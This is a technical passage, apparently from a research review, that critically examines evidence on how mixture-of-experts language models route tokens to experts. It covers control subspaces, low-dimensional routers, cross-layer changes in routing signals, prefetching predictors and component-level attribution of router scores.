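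Labzin and colleagues help explain the difference by proving that the chosen set of experts stays the same as long as every score moves by less than half the gap between the scores of the last expert chosen and the first one left out. When that gap is narrow, a weak direction can determine which expert gets the last place. A study of only the top experts will therefore tend to underestimate how many dimensions routing uses.

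### Similar hidden states get similar scores

Wang and colleagues approach the question by asking how far apart two tokens' router scores can be. Let d be the difference between their hidden states and R the router's matrix. Let Q be the projector onto the main directions along which hidden states vary. Splitting d into Qd and the remainder gives

R d = R Q d + R (d − Q d).

The length of a sum is never more than the sum of the lengths. Projecting Qd a second time does nothing, so RQd is also RQ applied to Qd, and its length is at most the length of Qd times the largest factor by which RQ can stretch a vector. Together these give the bound

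distance between scores ≤ (largest stretch of RQ) × (length of Qd) + (length of R(d − Qd)).

If hidden states vary almost entirely along the main directions, the last term is small, and two tokens that are close along those directions must get similar scores. In the first toy router, where C's row is the sum of A's and B's, the largest stretch is 1.73, so two hidden states 0.1 apart have scores at most 0.173 apart.

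The bound implies that similar hidden states get similar scores, but very different hidden states can also get the same scores, as measurements by Wang and colleagues show. Similarity between hidden states is therefore not necessary to explain similar expert use, although they call it "both necessary and sufficient." It isn't always sufficient either, since two nearly identical tokens can use different experts if the scores are almost tied. The bound also applies to any matrix, including a random one, so we can't use it to determine how many dimensions a trained router uses.

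Wang and colleagues found that the router in DeepSeek-V2-Lite was well aligned with the 1,200 main directions of the hidden states. When they shuffled or reversed the words of a text, the hidden states lined up less well with the router, and its choice of experts became less decisive. This evidence doesn't rely on individual coordinates, and it supports a mild form of amplification in which routers are sensitive to the ways ordinary text varies. But 1,200 directions is more than half of the hidden state's dimensions. Amplification is also limited, since Labzin and colleagues found that the highest-variance directions recover expert choices much less well than the control subspace does.

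### The direction that all tokens share

The largest part of a hidden state may be the least useful for choosing experts, because much of it can be the same for every token. Wang and colleagues prove that load balancing makes a router insensitive to this common part. Their proof starts from hidden states of the form m + v, where m is the same for all tokens and the variation v averages to zero.

Suppose the scores are small. Softmax is then almost a straight line, and with E experts, each one's probability is about

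1/E + (its score − the average score)/E.

Averaging over many tokens cancels the contribution of v and leaves only that of m. With three experts, if m adds 0.3, 0 and −0.3 to their scores, their average probabilities are about 0.43, 0.33 and 0.23. The load is balanced only when m adds the same amount to every score. The argument does not hold for large scores, where softmax is no longer close to linear and the variation does not cancel. It also considers only the balancing loss, while a real router must also support good text prediction, so Wang and colleagues expect the shared direction to be weaker in real routers but still present.

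In gpt-oss-20b, where they found this weakening, the hidden states of different tokens grow more alike with depth, but their expert use stops growing more alike after layer 11. Trinity-Mini trained without the loss and doesn't show the weakening. Its hidden states don't grow more alike with depth, so the router has less of a shared direction to suppress.

DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight are a closer comparison because they have the same architecture. DeepSeek-V2-Lite was trained with the loss, and its router is less aligned with the shared direction than with the next two. Moonlight was trained without the loss and doesn't show this pattern. But here too, the models used different optimizers, AdamW for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Muon for Moonlight. Separating the effects of the loss and the optimizer would require training the same model with each optimizer, both with and without the loss.

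A router can amplify coordinates with large values while suppressing the shared direction. Suppose two coordinates are both around 10 for every token, expert A has weights of 1 and −1 on them, and expert B has −1 and 1. The router amplifies these coordinates because its weights on them are large, but the shared part, (10, 10), adds zero to both scores. The small difference between the coordinates therefore determines the expert. A token at (11, 9) goes to A, and one at (9, 11) goes to B. A probe trained on these two coordinates would also predict the expert perfectly.

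DeepSeek-V2-Lite appears to be a real case of this, since it has the highest average correlation in Ye and colleagues' list and also shows the suppression that Wang and colleagues describe. Repeating the correlation after subtracting each coordinate's average and centring the router's rows could show how much of the amplification affects the choice of experts.

### Routers built with few dimensions

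Another way to find out how many dimensions routing needs is to train models whose routers use only a few. In *L2R*, Yang, Togo and colleagues (2026) gave OLMoE a router that first compresses the hidden state to two numbers. Each expert has one or more anchors, which are learned points in the same plane. The router also uses a new scoring rule, based on the angle between the token and the expert's anchors, that limits the effect of their lengths. The researchers trained each version of the model from scratch on 10 billion tokens and averaged its scores on a set of benchmarks.

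| Dimensions | Scoring rule | Anchors per expert | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rank | Standard | 1 | 40.5 |
| 2 | Standard | 1 | 40.6 |
| Full rank | New | 1 | 42.1 |
| 2 | New | 1 | 41.9 |
| 2 | New | 4 | 42.0 |
| 8 | New | 4 | 41.0 |
| 32 | New | 4 | 41.9 |
| 2 | New | 16 | 43.4 |

With the scoring rule and the number of anchors held fixed, two dimensions do about as well as the full rank, so compression doesn't explain the main reported gain, from 40.5 to 43.4. The gain comes from the new scoring rule and perhaps from the additional anchors. Yang and colleagues report no error bars. On MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test, the best and worst versions scored 27.6 and 22.7 percent, both close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

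Two-dimensional routing shows no visible loss on these benchmarks, which is still striking because it greatly restricts the sets of experts a layer can select. In a plane, with one anchor per expert, the ranking of the experts depends only on the token's direction. As that direction turns through a full circle, any two experts trade places at most twice. OLMoE's 64 experts form 2,016 pairs, so the ranking changes at most 4,032 times, and the layer can select at most 4,032 of its 4.4 billion possible sets. Specifying the selected set therefore takes at most about 12 bits instead of 32.

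Compression made routing fragile under the standard scoring rule. When Yang and colleagues added slight random noise to the router's input, the full-rank router kept the same top expert for 97 percent of tokens, but the two-dimensional one did so for only 67 percent. One would expect this with 64 experts crowded into two dimensions. The new rule raised the two-dimensional router's figure to 98 percent. The compressed router with 16 anchors has about a sixteenth as many parameters as the standard one, but it made text generation slightly slower, at 47 milliseconds per step instead of 44.

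Compressing the router's input measurably reduced quality in a different design. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained small models of about 80 million parameters with 1,024 tiny experts per layer. The hidden state also has 1,024 dimensions, so a standard router could use all of them. Their router projects the hidden state to 64 dimensions and scores each expert by the cosine of the angle between the token and the expert's learned point. They measured quality by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

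Five versions of this cosine router, including one that picks 12 experts at once and another that picks 4 in each of three rounds, ended between 33.9 and 34.7 over 15 training runs. A standard linear router reached 32.8. Widening the cosine router from 64 to 341 dimensions, which gave it as many parameters as the linear one, brought it to 33.1, so most of the gap came from the router's size and only a little from the use of cosines. In smaller models trained briefly, however, routing in the full 768 dimensions was 3 percent worse than in 64. Short training runs may therefore make narrow routers look better than they are, which is a reason for caution about the two-dimensional OLMoE.

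Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that the design of the routing barely affects quality. Their models are a weak test of this, though, because having experts improved them little. A dense model with the same computation per token scored 34.5, only about half a point worse than the best cosine router. Fixed random expert points scored 35.0 and a fixed rule with no learning scored 36.0, both worse than the dense model. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), the same researchers argue that a small routing space is useful because people can read an expert's role from the position of its point, although linear routers allow comparable steering.

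Narrow routers bring the clearest gains when the computation they save is used to add experts. Wong and colleagues split the router's matrix into two thin ones, so that adding an expert takes much less computation. With the computation per token held about constant, a model with a 64-dimensional router could have 1,536 experts per layer instead of 128, and its perplexity fell from 14.0 to 12.0. It also had five times as many parameters in total, so the narrow router helped by making the extra parameters possible.

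To test router compression alone, one experiment kept the experts fixed and trained models to memorise a phone book of names and eight-digit numbers. With 192 experts, a model with a 16-dimensional router stored as many entries as one with a standard router. But the pairing of names with numbers is arbitrary, so the router only has to spread the entries evenly and send each name to the same experts every time. Ordinary text may need more dimensions because it can matter which tokens share an expert.

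## How does the control subspace change from layer to layer?

Each MoE layer has its own router, so Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 control subspaces, one per layer. Ye and colleagues argue that the routing signal "rotates" from one subspace to the next because the experts in each layer turn content into the next layer's routing signal.

The routing signal could change in two ways, though. The model could rewrite the hidden state between one router and the next, as the hand-off requires, or the hidden state could stay nearly the same while the two routers read different directions of it. The measurements behind the rotation claim don't distinguish these cases, but experiments aimed at speeding up MoE models nearly do.

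### The evidence for rotation

Ye and colleagues compared the router-visible and router-blind parts of each token's hidden state separately between one MoE layer and the next. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The router-blind parts settled at a similarity of 0.75 to 0.90, while the router-visible parts were much less similar.

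Their next-layer probes show a similar contrast, with about 35 percent accuracy for the router-visible part and 65 to 75 percent for the router-blind part. They conclude that "what drives routing at one layer becomes irrelevant at the next."

But 35 percent is high for an irrelevant signal. A random guess would be right about 3 percent of the time with 32 experts and less than 1 percent with 128. Some experts rank first more often than others, which makes guessing easier, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

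The router-blind result is also weaker evidence for a hand-off than it looks, because the router-blind part predicts the *current* layer's top expert about as well, although it doesn't influence that choice.

### What to expect if nothing changed

Ye and colleagues don't say what similarities we should expect if the hidden state stayed exactly the same between layers, so we calculate them below. None of the papers contains this calculation.

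Consecutive routers can read different parts of the same hidden state. For example, a hidden state might have 100 entries, all equal to 1, with one router reading only the first entry and the next router reading only the second. The router-visible parts are then (1, 0, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, …), which have a cosine similarity of 0. The router-blind parts each contain 99 ones and share 98 of them, so their similarity is 98/99, or about 0.99. The hidden state is the same in both cases, but the signal seems to have changed completely and the content hardly at all.

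The general case replaces single entries with random subspaces. Let the hidden state h have length 1 and D dimensions, and let each router read a random subspace of r dimensions. Projecting h onto such a subspace keeps about r/D of its squared length. The projection consists of a small piece along h, of length r/D, and a remainder in a random direction perpendicular to h. The remainders from two routers are nearly perpendicular to each other, so only the pieces along h contribute to the dot product, which is about (r/D)². Cosine similarity divides this by the product of the two lengths, which is r/D:

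visible similarity ≈ (r/D)² / (r/D) = r/D

blind similarity ≈ (1 − r/D)² / (1 − r/D) = 1 − r/D.

With 64 dimensions out of 2,048, the visible similarity is about 0.03 and the blind similarity about 0.97. These are the values for all six of the models that Ye and colleagues studied:

| Model | Visible similarity | Blind similarity |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, GLM-4.5-Air | 0.03 | 0.97 |
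| Granite-4-Tiny | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.06 | 0.94 |

A large gap between the two parts would appear even if no layer changed the hidden state. The router-blind part contains at least 94 percent of the dimensions, so its stability is mostly the stability of the whole hidden state. The measured values of 0.75 to 0.90 are below the no-change baseline, so the hidden state does change. If its overall similarity between neighbouring layers is c, both baseline values are multiplied by c, and a c between 0.77 and 0.93 would reproduce the measured range in OLMoE.

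Trained routers put large weights on coordinates with large activations rather than reading random directions. If the same coordinates have large activations in neighbouring layers, those layers' control subspaces will overlap more than random ones. A component that all tokens share could also raise the visible similarity, since Ye and colleagues' definition doesn't remove it. We therefore can't use the baseline to determine how much of the measured change is due to different reading directions, but it does show that the gap alone isn't evidence of rewriting.

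The same reasoning applies to the probes. Suppose the hidden state varied equally in all directions across tokens, did not change between layers, and was fed to two random routers. In OLMoE, the part of the hidden state that the first router uses would account for about 3 percent of the variation in the second router's scores, so a probe would do only slightly better than guessing. The actual figure of 35 percent suggests that neighbouring routing signals have *more* in common than they would if the routers' directions were unrelated.

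Two further measurements would distinguish between the explanations. One would project the same hidden state onto both layers' control subspaces, so that only the reading directions differ. The other would give the same router the hidden states from both layers, so that only the hidden state differs.

### Running the next router early

Research on faster inference includes a measurement close to the one with a fixed router. A large MoE model may not fit in a graphics processor's memory, so some systems keep the experts in slower memory and load them when a router selects them, and the processor has to wait while they load. A system that can predict the next layer's experts can load them while the current layer is still running, which engineers call prefetching.

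*Accurate Expert Predictions in MoE Inference via Cross-Layer Gate* (Fang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes a predictor that needs no training. It runs the next layer's router on the vector that enters the current layer's router. That vector does not yet include the output of the current layer's experts or the next layer's attention heads. If the current layer's experts had to produce the next routing signal, the prediction should be poor.

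*Speculating Experts Accelerates Inference for Mixture-of-Experts* (Madan, Singhania and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on Qwen3-30B-A3B. After the first two layers, it correctly predicted about 90 percent of the eight chosen experts on average, compared with 6 percent for random guessing. *SpecPrefetch* (Kong, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested Fang and colleagues' method on two models that process both images and text, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny. The method correctly predicted 81 to 86 percent of the chosen experts on five benchmarks.

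Fang and colleagues report a higher figure of 97 percent for their full prefetching method, but it reaches that figure by loading extra experts. Without them, the comparable figure is 78.8 percent.

Qwen3-30B-A3B is also one of the models in which Ye and colleagues found that the router-visible part changes substantially between layers. The two results are consistent if the hidden state already contains most of the next routing signal, in directions that the current router doesn't read. In this model, then, the "rotation" seems to come more from routers reading different directions than from layers rewriting the signal.

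The first two layers of Qwen3 are an exception. Madan and colleagues found that the router's input changes much more there, and their predictions were much worse. The input changes more in the gpt-oss models than in Qwen3, especially in the first and last layers.

### What the experts add

The gpt-oss models provide the best evidence for a hand-off. Madan and colleagues recorded each expert's average output in advance. For each token, they weighted the chosen experts' averages by the router's weights and added them to the hidden state before running the next router on it. This brought the hidden state closer to the next router's real input. It substantially reduced the errors in gpt-oss but made almost no difference in Qwen3.

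Experts in gpt-oss push the hidden state in directions that the next router reads, but the added vector depends only on which experts ran and how much weight each one had. The router-visible part of the hidden state determines both, so this share of the next router's signal comes from the current routing decision. Ye and colleagues instead describe a signal that comes from content the current router does not read.

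Predictions made from past routing choices alone, without the hidden state, support the idea that one routing decision contains information about the next. Zhao, Bunescu and colleagues (2026), in *A Spatio-Temporal Expert Prefetching Framework for Efficient MoE-based LLM Inference*, built a table that lists, for each expert, the next-layer experts that most often run after it. They combined it with a record of the experts the previous token used, and report a prediction accuracy of 85 percent. However, the method can predict more experts than the model will run, which makes high accuracy easier to reach. In a model that picks 6 of 64 experts, the six chosen experts have six entries each, so the table could list as many as 36 experts for the next layer.

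One way to find out what the experts contribute beyond this is to read the hidden state after they have run but before the next attention step. *Pre-Attention Expert Prediction and Prefetching for Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) does this with small networks, which predicted the chosen experts with 93 percent accuracy in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 95 percent in Qwen3-30B and 98 percent in Phi-mini-MoE. The paper compares these results with 78.8 percent for running the next router early. Taken at face value, the comparison would mean that the experts supply most of the missing information and attention very little.

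The comparison changes two things at once, because the networks read a later hidden state and were also trained on 10 million examples. The reported accuracies are also for each model's first layer, so no earlier MoE layer could have passed anything to it. In Qwen3, the hidden state before the first attention step is just the token's embedding, so the network could simply learn which experts each token in the vocabulary is usually routed to. The researchers report similar or better accuracy in other layers but don't give figures.

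Kong and colleagues trained a small linear map for each pair of neighbouring layers to predict the next router's scores from the current router's input. These maps recovered 82 to 90 percent of the chosen experts, compared with 81 to 86 percent for the untrained method. In their two models, then, the experts and attention heads between two routers change fewer than one in five expert choices, and a linear correction can predict some of those changes.

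These tests cover only the next layer, so they could miss information that experts write but no router reads until five or ten layers later. Since each layer adds to the residual stream and removes little, many small additions could eventually determine most of the routing signal, even though each one barely affects the next router.

Kong and colleagues also trained a single network to make the predictions for every layer, but it did worse than the separate maps on every benchmark. On a set of programming problems, the single network recovered 53 percent of DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny's chosen experts, compared with 82 percent for the separate maps, which had about the same number of parameters in total. A rule that works for one pair of layers evidently doesn't transfer directly to another, but Labzin and colleagues find that much of it does transfer once each layer's coordinates are rotated to match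 the others.

### Aligning the coordinates

In OLMoE, 63 numbers describe a token's routing signal at each layer. Rotating these coordinates doesn't affect the router's output, so comparing them directly between layers would mix real changes with arbitrary differences in orientation.

Here is an example with three tokens and two coordinates:

| Token | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
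| B | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| C | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |

Each token's layer-2 vector is perpendicular to its layer-1 vector, so their similarity is 0. But a quarter turn anticlockwise maps all three layer-1 vectors exactly onto the layer-2 vectors. Some rotation would always work for a single token, but here the same rotation works for all three, which means the tokens have kept their arrangement relative to one another.

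With real data, no rotation fits exactly. Orthogonal Procrustes analysis finds the rotation (or reflection) that brings one set of points as close as possible to another, measured by the sum of squared distances. A singular value decomposition gives the exact solution to this problem.

Aligning layers two at a time can give inconsistent results. Rotating layer 1 to match layer 2, and the result to match layer 3, may not agree with rotating layer 1 directly to match layer 3. Labzin and colleagues therefore use *generalised* Procrustes analysis, which aligns all the layers to one template. If X_ℓ is a table of coordinates at layer ℓ with one row per token, Q_ℓ is that layer's rotation and M is the template, the method minimises

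|X₁Q₁ − M|² + |X₂Q₂ − M|² + … + |X_L Q_L − M|².

One can fit the template and the rotations by alternating between two steps until the result settles. The first step keeps the rotations fixed and averages the rotated tables, which gives the best template for those rotations. The second keeps the template fixed and finds each layer's best rotation using the exact solution described above.

Using Wikipedia text, they applied this to the four models whose router ranks they had measured. They centred each layer's coordinates and put them on a common scale, then fitted the rotations on one set of texts. They tested the rotations on other texts, so the alignment couldn't succeed just by overfitting to particular tokens.

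On the new texts, the aligned routing signals for the same token at different layers had an average similarity of 0.43 to 0.58, depending on the model. Even unrelated routers would show some similarity. OLMoE's average was 0.55, while aligning two random 63-dimensional subspaces of its 2,048 dimensions would give about 0.15 if the hidden state stayed the same between layers and varied equally in all directions across tokens. Real hidden states vary more in some directions than in others, which would raise this baseline. The fairest comparison would therefore use random subspaces of the model's own hidden states, but Labzin and colleagues don't report the aligned similarity for these.

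### One transition for all the layers

Labzin and colleagues then asked whether a single linear rule could predict how the aligned signal changes at every layer. Call the aligned signal z. The rule is

z at the next layer ≈ A × (z at this layer) + b,

with the same matrix A and the same constant vector b throughout the model. In the original coordinates, each pair of neighbouring layers would have a matrix of its own, F_ℓ. After alignment, that matrix becomes

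Q_{ℓ+1}ᵀ F_ℓ Q_ℓ.

The hypothesis is that this product is about the same across many layers. If so, transitions that look different are the same transition expressed in different coordinates.

They measured the quality of each prediction with R², the share of the variation that the prediction explains. An R² of 1 means the prediction is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than always predicting the average. The table compares the shared rule with a rule that assumes no change after alignment, and with separate rules for each pair of layers.

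| Model | No change | Shared rule | Separate rules | Shared as a share of separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite (32 experts) | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 88% |
| OLMoE | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 88% |
| Phi-tiny | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 90% |
| IBM model with shared experts | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 79% |

One shared rule therefore predicts nearly as well as the 15 to 39 separate rules it replaces. The percentages in the last column somewhat overstate its performance, because they include whatever one could predict by assuming no change. A stricter measure is how much of the gap between "no change" and the separate rules the shared rule closes, which ranges from 54 percent in Phi-tiny to 75 percent in OLMoE.

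The alignment is essential, since without it the shared rule's R² was only 0.03 to 0.22. Giving each layer a random rotation produced about the same range, which makes sense if the original coordinates are arbitrary. Lining up the coordinates by how much the signal varies along each one was worse, at 0.01 to 0.11. Canonical correlation analysis, which looks for correlated directions in two sets of data, reached 0.11 to 0.20. Shuffling the tokens, so that Procrustes alignment matched one token's signal with another's, removed almost all of its benefit.

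However, the shared rule saves fewer parameters than it seems to. Labzin and colleagues count about 4,000 parameters for OLMoE's shared rule and 60,500 for the separate ones, but they leave out the rotations that align the layers. A rotation in 63 dimensions has 1,953 free angles, so 16 layers need about 31,000. Separate rules don't need alignment, because each one can incorporate its layer's rotation. Counting the angles, the shared rule saves about 40 percent of the parameters instead of 93 percent.

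Much of the difference between layers is therefore in the rotations. The result still constrains how the signal can change, because a rotation can't stretch some directions and shrink others as a general matrix can. In these models, the stretching and shrinking are similar from layer to layer, but the orientation is specific to each layer.

### A predictable signal and a useful one

Labzin and colleagues tested whether the routing signal is predictable simply because the whole hidden state changes slowly. They compared the signal with an equal number of principal components, the directions of highest variance, which recovered far fewer of the chosen experts.

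| Model | R² for the next routing signal | R² for the next principal components |
|---|---|---|
| Granite (32 experts) | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| OLMoE | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Phi-tiny | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| IBM model with shared experts | 0.37 | 0.81 |

The principal components are much easier to predict, so predictability across layers is not unique to routing. Phi-tiny's figure for the routing signal is much lower here than the 0.71 in the previous comparison. The researchers used different text samples for the two comparisons, but they don't explain why the result changed so much for Phi-tiny and so little for the other three models.

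This is better support for Ye and colleagues than their own similarity measurements, because neither side has an advantage in size. The routing signal changes less predictably than the principal components of the hidden state. But principal components are a demanding comparison, because many layers have built up the directions with large variation, so a single layer's addition changes them relatively little. A comparison with random directions could show whether the routing signal is unusually changeable or the principal components are unusually stable.

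Some directions in the routing signal are more predictable than others. Labzin and colleagues ran OLMoE using predictions of its compressed routing signal and measured the damage as the increase in the model's loss. Loss is the penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability, and an increase of 0.1 raises perplexity by about 11 percent.

| Dimensions kept | R² of the prediction | Increase in loss |
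|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| 31 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| 63 | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Perplexity rises by about 80 percent with two dimensions but by only about 13 percent with all 63, even though the two-dimensional signal is the easiest to predict. The researchers interpret this as a small core that changes in much the same way throughout the model, plus many less predictable dimensions that carry details needed for routing. The IBM model doesn't show such a core, since its predictions became more accurate as the number of dimensions increased. The OLMoE figures come from only one of the three text samples.

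### Running the model on predicted signals

A prediction can explain much of the variation in a signal and still miss the parts the model uses. Labzin and colleagues tested for this in Granite by replacing the routing signals in layers 9 to 13 with predictions. Each layer still used its own matrix to convert the predicted signal into scores.

| Prediction | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| Aligned, shared rule | 0.007 |
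| Aligned, no change | 0.014 |
| Shared rule without alignment | 0.112 |
| Shared rule with the layers' rotations shuffled | 0.101 |
| Shared rule in a random subspace of the same size | 0.150 |

The shared rule increased the loss less than a tenth as much with the correct rotations as with shuffled ones. The alignment therefore preserves information that the routers use. Most of the benefit comes from the alignment, since assuming no change from layer to layer also increased the loss only slightly. The shared rule halved that increase, but the difference was only 0.007.

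The advantage over "no change" was smaller elsewhere. In layers 8 and 9 of OLMoE, the shared rule reduced the damage from 0.038 to 0.032. Over ten consecutive routers in Phi-tiny, it reduced the damage from 0.32 to 0.30. It wasn't consistently better in the IBM model, although using predicted signals in some short runs of layers there caused no measurable harm.

An increase of 0.30 raises perplexity by about 35 percent, so errors clearly build up when predictions replace many routers in a row. An incorrect prediction can select the wrong experts, whose output alters the hidden state, so the next prediction starts from a hidden state that is already wrong. Labzin and colleagues report that errors grow quickly when routers are skipped repeatedly, and they limit their claim to prediction over short distances.

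They also found that layers can't share a router. Model quality fell sharply when they averaged router weights across layers or used the same weights in several layers. This is compatible with a shared transition, because the transition rule predicts where a token's signal will be at the next layer, not how that layer divides the space among its experts. Each layer divides it differently, so expert 5 in one layer doesn't correspond to expert 5 in the next.

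### What "rotates" can mean

A strict rotation preserves every length and angle. If the routing signals of different layers differed only by such a rotation, aligning them and assuming no further change would give an R² of 1. The actual values range from 0.14 to 0.61, so a strict rotation describes a good part of the change in Phi-tiny but very little of it in the IBM model.

The Procrustes rotations only reorient the coordinates inside each layer's subspace, so they also don't measure how far the control subspace turns within the full hidden state. Two routers could read the same 63 directions and still need a large rotation if their coordinates were listed in a different order. The angles between the two routers' row spaces would measure how far the subspace itself turns, and calculating them requires only the trained weights. Neither Ye and colleagues nor Labzin and colleagues report these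 angles.

In a looser sense, "rotates" means that neighbouring routers respond to different directions of the hidden state. The prefetching results support this for Qwen3 after its first two layers, where the next router can make most of its choices from a hidden state that the current experts haven't yet changed. This doesn't mean the earlier signal has become irrelevant, since both the probes and the aligned signals show that neighbouring layers' routing information overlaps.

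This also affects the argument that rotation forces experts to specialise in combination. Even without a hand-off, routers that read different directions of a nearly constant hidden state could sort tokens in different ways, just as one can sort the same books by subject and then by age. But two directions can encode the same property of a token, in which case the second router's choice adds little information to the first's. The overlap between aligned signals suggests that this happens to some extent, so a path through ten layers probably distinguishes fewer kinds of token than ten independent choices would.

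## Which parts of the model write the routing signal?

Prefetching experiments mostly test predictions one layer ahead, so they can miss a component whose output affects routers much deeper in the model. In *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such components by tracing each expert's score back to what each earlier part of the model added to the residual stream. This works because the hidden state is the sum of those additions and the router is linear, so each score is also a sum.

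### Splitting a score

Take one expert in layer ℓ, and call its row in the router's matrix g. By the time the hidden state reaches this router, it contains the token's embedding, the outputs of attention layers 1 to ℓ, and the outputs of MoE layers 1 to ℓ − 1. Multiplying g by each of these separately gives

score = g · embedding + g · (each attention output, 1 to ℓ) + g · (each MoE output, 1 to ℓ − 1).

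OLMoE has 16 layers, so a score in its last layer has 1 + 16 + 15 = 32 contributions. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers, there are 96. One can also split an attention layer's contribution by head and an MoE layer's contribution by expert.

Normalisation makes it harder to split a router score into contributions from each component, because it divides the hidden state by a number that depends on all the components together. Li, Zhang and colleagues divide every component by the actual value of this number, so the contributions still add up to the real score. Deleting a component from the router's input would change the number, but that change alone wouldn't affect how the experts rank unless the router adds constants to the scores.

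As an example, take the altered router from the earlier worked example, with rows (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 1, 0), and ignore normalisation:

| Component | Vector | A | B | C | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 3 | 1 | −1 | 2.67 |
| Attention output | (0, 0, 5, 3) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| MoE output | (−1, 2, 0, 0) | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Hidden state (sum) | (1, 2, 6, 3) | 7 | 8 | 3 | 4.67 |

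The last column is the variance of the scores across the experts, which Li, Zhang and colleagues use to measure a component's influence. The attention output is by far the longest vector, but it adds 5 to every score, so it doesn't change the ranking.

### Length inside the control subspace

Li, Zhang and colleagues prove that a component's variance can't exceed a limit proportional to its squared length. The centred router that Labzin and colleagues use, with the average row subtracted from every row, gives an exact formula. Call this matrix R_c, and call the component u after normalisation. Multiplying u by R_c gives each expert's score minus the average score, so with E experts

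variance = (squared length of R_c u) / E.

The singular value decomposition then splits the squared length by direction:

variance = (s₁²p₁² + s₂²p₂² + …) / E,

where each s is the strength of one direction in the control subspace and each p is how far the component extends along it. Anything outside the control subspace adds nothing. In the table, the embedding and the MoE output have the same length, but the embedding has more influence because of where it points.

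DeepSeek-V2-Lite has an expert that earlier research labelled a "super expert" because its outputs are so large. It ranks only 55th of the 64 experts in its layer for influence on later routers.

Variance is still an imperfect measure of influence. In the example, the embedding has a higher variance than the MoE output, but deleting the embedding would leave B in first place, while deleting the MoE output would put A first. Two high-variance components can also cancel each other out.

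A more serious problem is that the variance measure doesn't distinguish a constant preference for certain experts from one that changes with the token. Li, Zhang and colleagues calculate the variance across experts for each token, then average over tokens. An attention layer that always adds 3 to expert A's score would therefore have high variance, even though it acts as a fixed bias and carries no information about the token.

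### Embeddings, attention and experts

They applied the method to OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B, an older model with only 8 large experts per layer. Depending on the experiment, they used 1,000 or 5,000 samples of web text from C4, each cut to its first 32 tokens. They left the first token out of the main averages because it behaves very differently from the others.

In OLMoE, the embedding strongly influences the first two routers, and its influence then fades quickly. This is probably partly because later layers keep adding to the residual stream, so normalisation shrinks the embedding's share. This measure includes only the embedding's direct contribution. Every later component also computes its output from a hidden state that began as the embedding, and the method attributes that output to the later component.

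The scores that come directly from embeddings cluster partly by part of speech. Li, Zhang and colleagues plotted them with t-SNE, which draws long vectors as points on a page and tries to keep similar ones together. Function words such as determiners and conjunctions mostly formed separate clumps, while nouns, verbs and other content words were mixed together. A token's embedding is the same wherever the token occurs, so these scores can't distinguish "drink" the noun from "drink" the verb. Some clumps may also be a single common word repeated many times, since every "the" contributes nearly the same scores.

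Beyond the first few layers, MoE outputs usually influence routing more than attention outputs do. In OLMoE, the exceptions are the first four routers. The first router has no MoE layer before it, so only the embedding and attention can influence it.

The 32-token limit may make attention look less important than it is. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and here it could draw on at most 31. In a long document, a head might use information from a name or definition thousands of tokens back. Li, Zhang and colleagues repeated the OLMoE analysis on mathematical reasoning text and found much the same pattern, but this doesn't show what happens with longer texts.

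Attention heads that move specific information can noticeably influence routing. The researchers gave OLMoE 5,000 prompts of the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They found the heads that matter for the answer by altering each head's effect on the output. These heads tended to influence the last router more than heads with no clear role in the task did. The information a model uses to choose its next word can therefore also affect which experts run.

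The paper also reports that components tend to promote experts in nearby layers and inhibit experts in more distant ones. This is harder to interpret because the averages include any amount a component adds equally to every expert's score, even though that amount doesn't affect which experts are chosen.

### Experts with a long reach

A few experts influence routing far more than the rest. In OLMoE, expert 9 in layer 1 and expert 14 in layer 4 (counting layers from 0) influence routers through much of the model. Their influence peaks around layer 6 and again near layer 10, then declines. The influence of expert 30 in layer 2 instead grows all the way to the last layer. In Qwen3, one expert in layer 2 influences nearly every later router more than any other expert does.

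To check that variance reflects real changes in ranking, Li, Zhang and colleagues removed the contribution of each layer-1 expert in OLMoE in turn and measured how many places the top eight experts moved in layers 5, 10 and 15. Removing expert 9 moved them much further than removing any other. Across the layer-1 experts, the rank correlation between variance and movement was 0.60 for layer 5, 0.71 for layer 10 and 0.58 for layer 15, which makes variance a reasonable but imprecise guide to an expert's influence.

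They then set individual experts' outputs to zero while the model ran. Without expert 9's output, layers 1 and 4 both lost their unusual influence on later routers. Without expert 14's output, layer 1 kept only a little of this influence. Removing a different layer-1 expert, the one with the second-largest influence on layer 10, left both layers' unusual influence in place. The researchers conclude that expert 9 activates expert 14 and that the two must act together to have their full effect.

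This is causal evidence that one expert's output changes what a later layer contributes to routing, but it doesn't show how. Expert 9's output might lead layer 4's router to choose expert 14, or expert 14 might run anyway and write something different. The researchers measured layer 4's influence on later routers, which could decrease under either explanation.

A vector that one of these experts writes once affects many routers in a row, which is hard to reconcile with the claim by Ye and colleagues that whatever drives routing at one layer becomes irrelevant at the next. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happens because routers in different layers are partly aligned, so they read some of the same directions.

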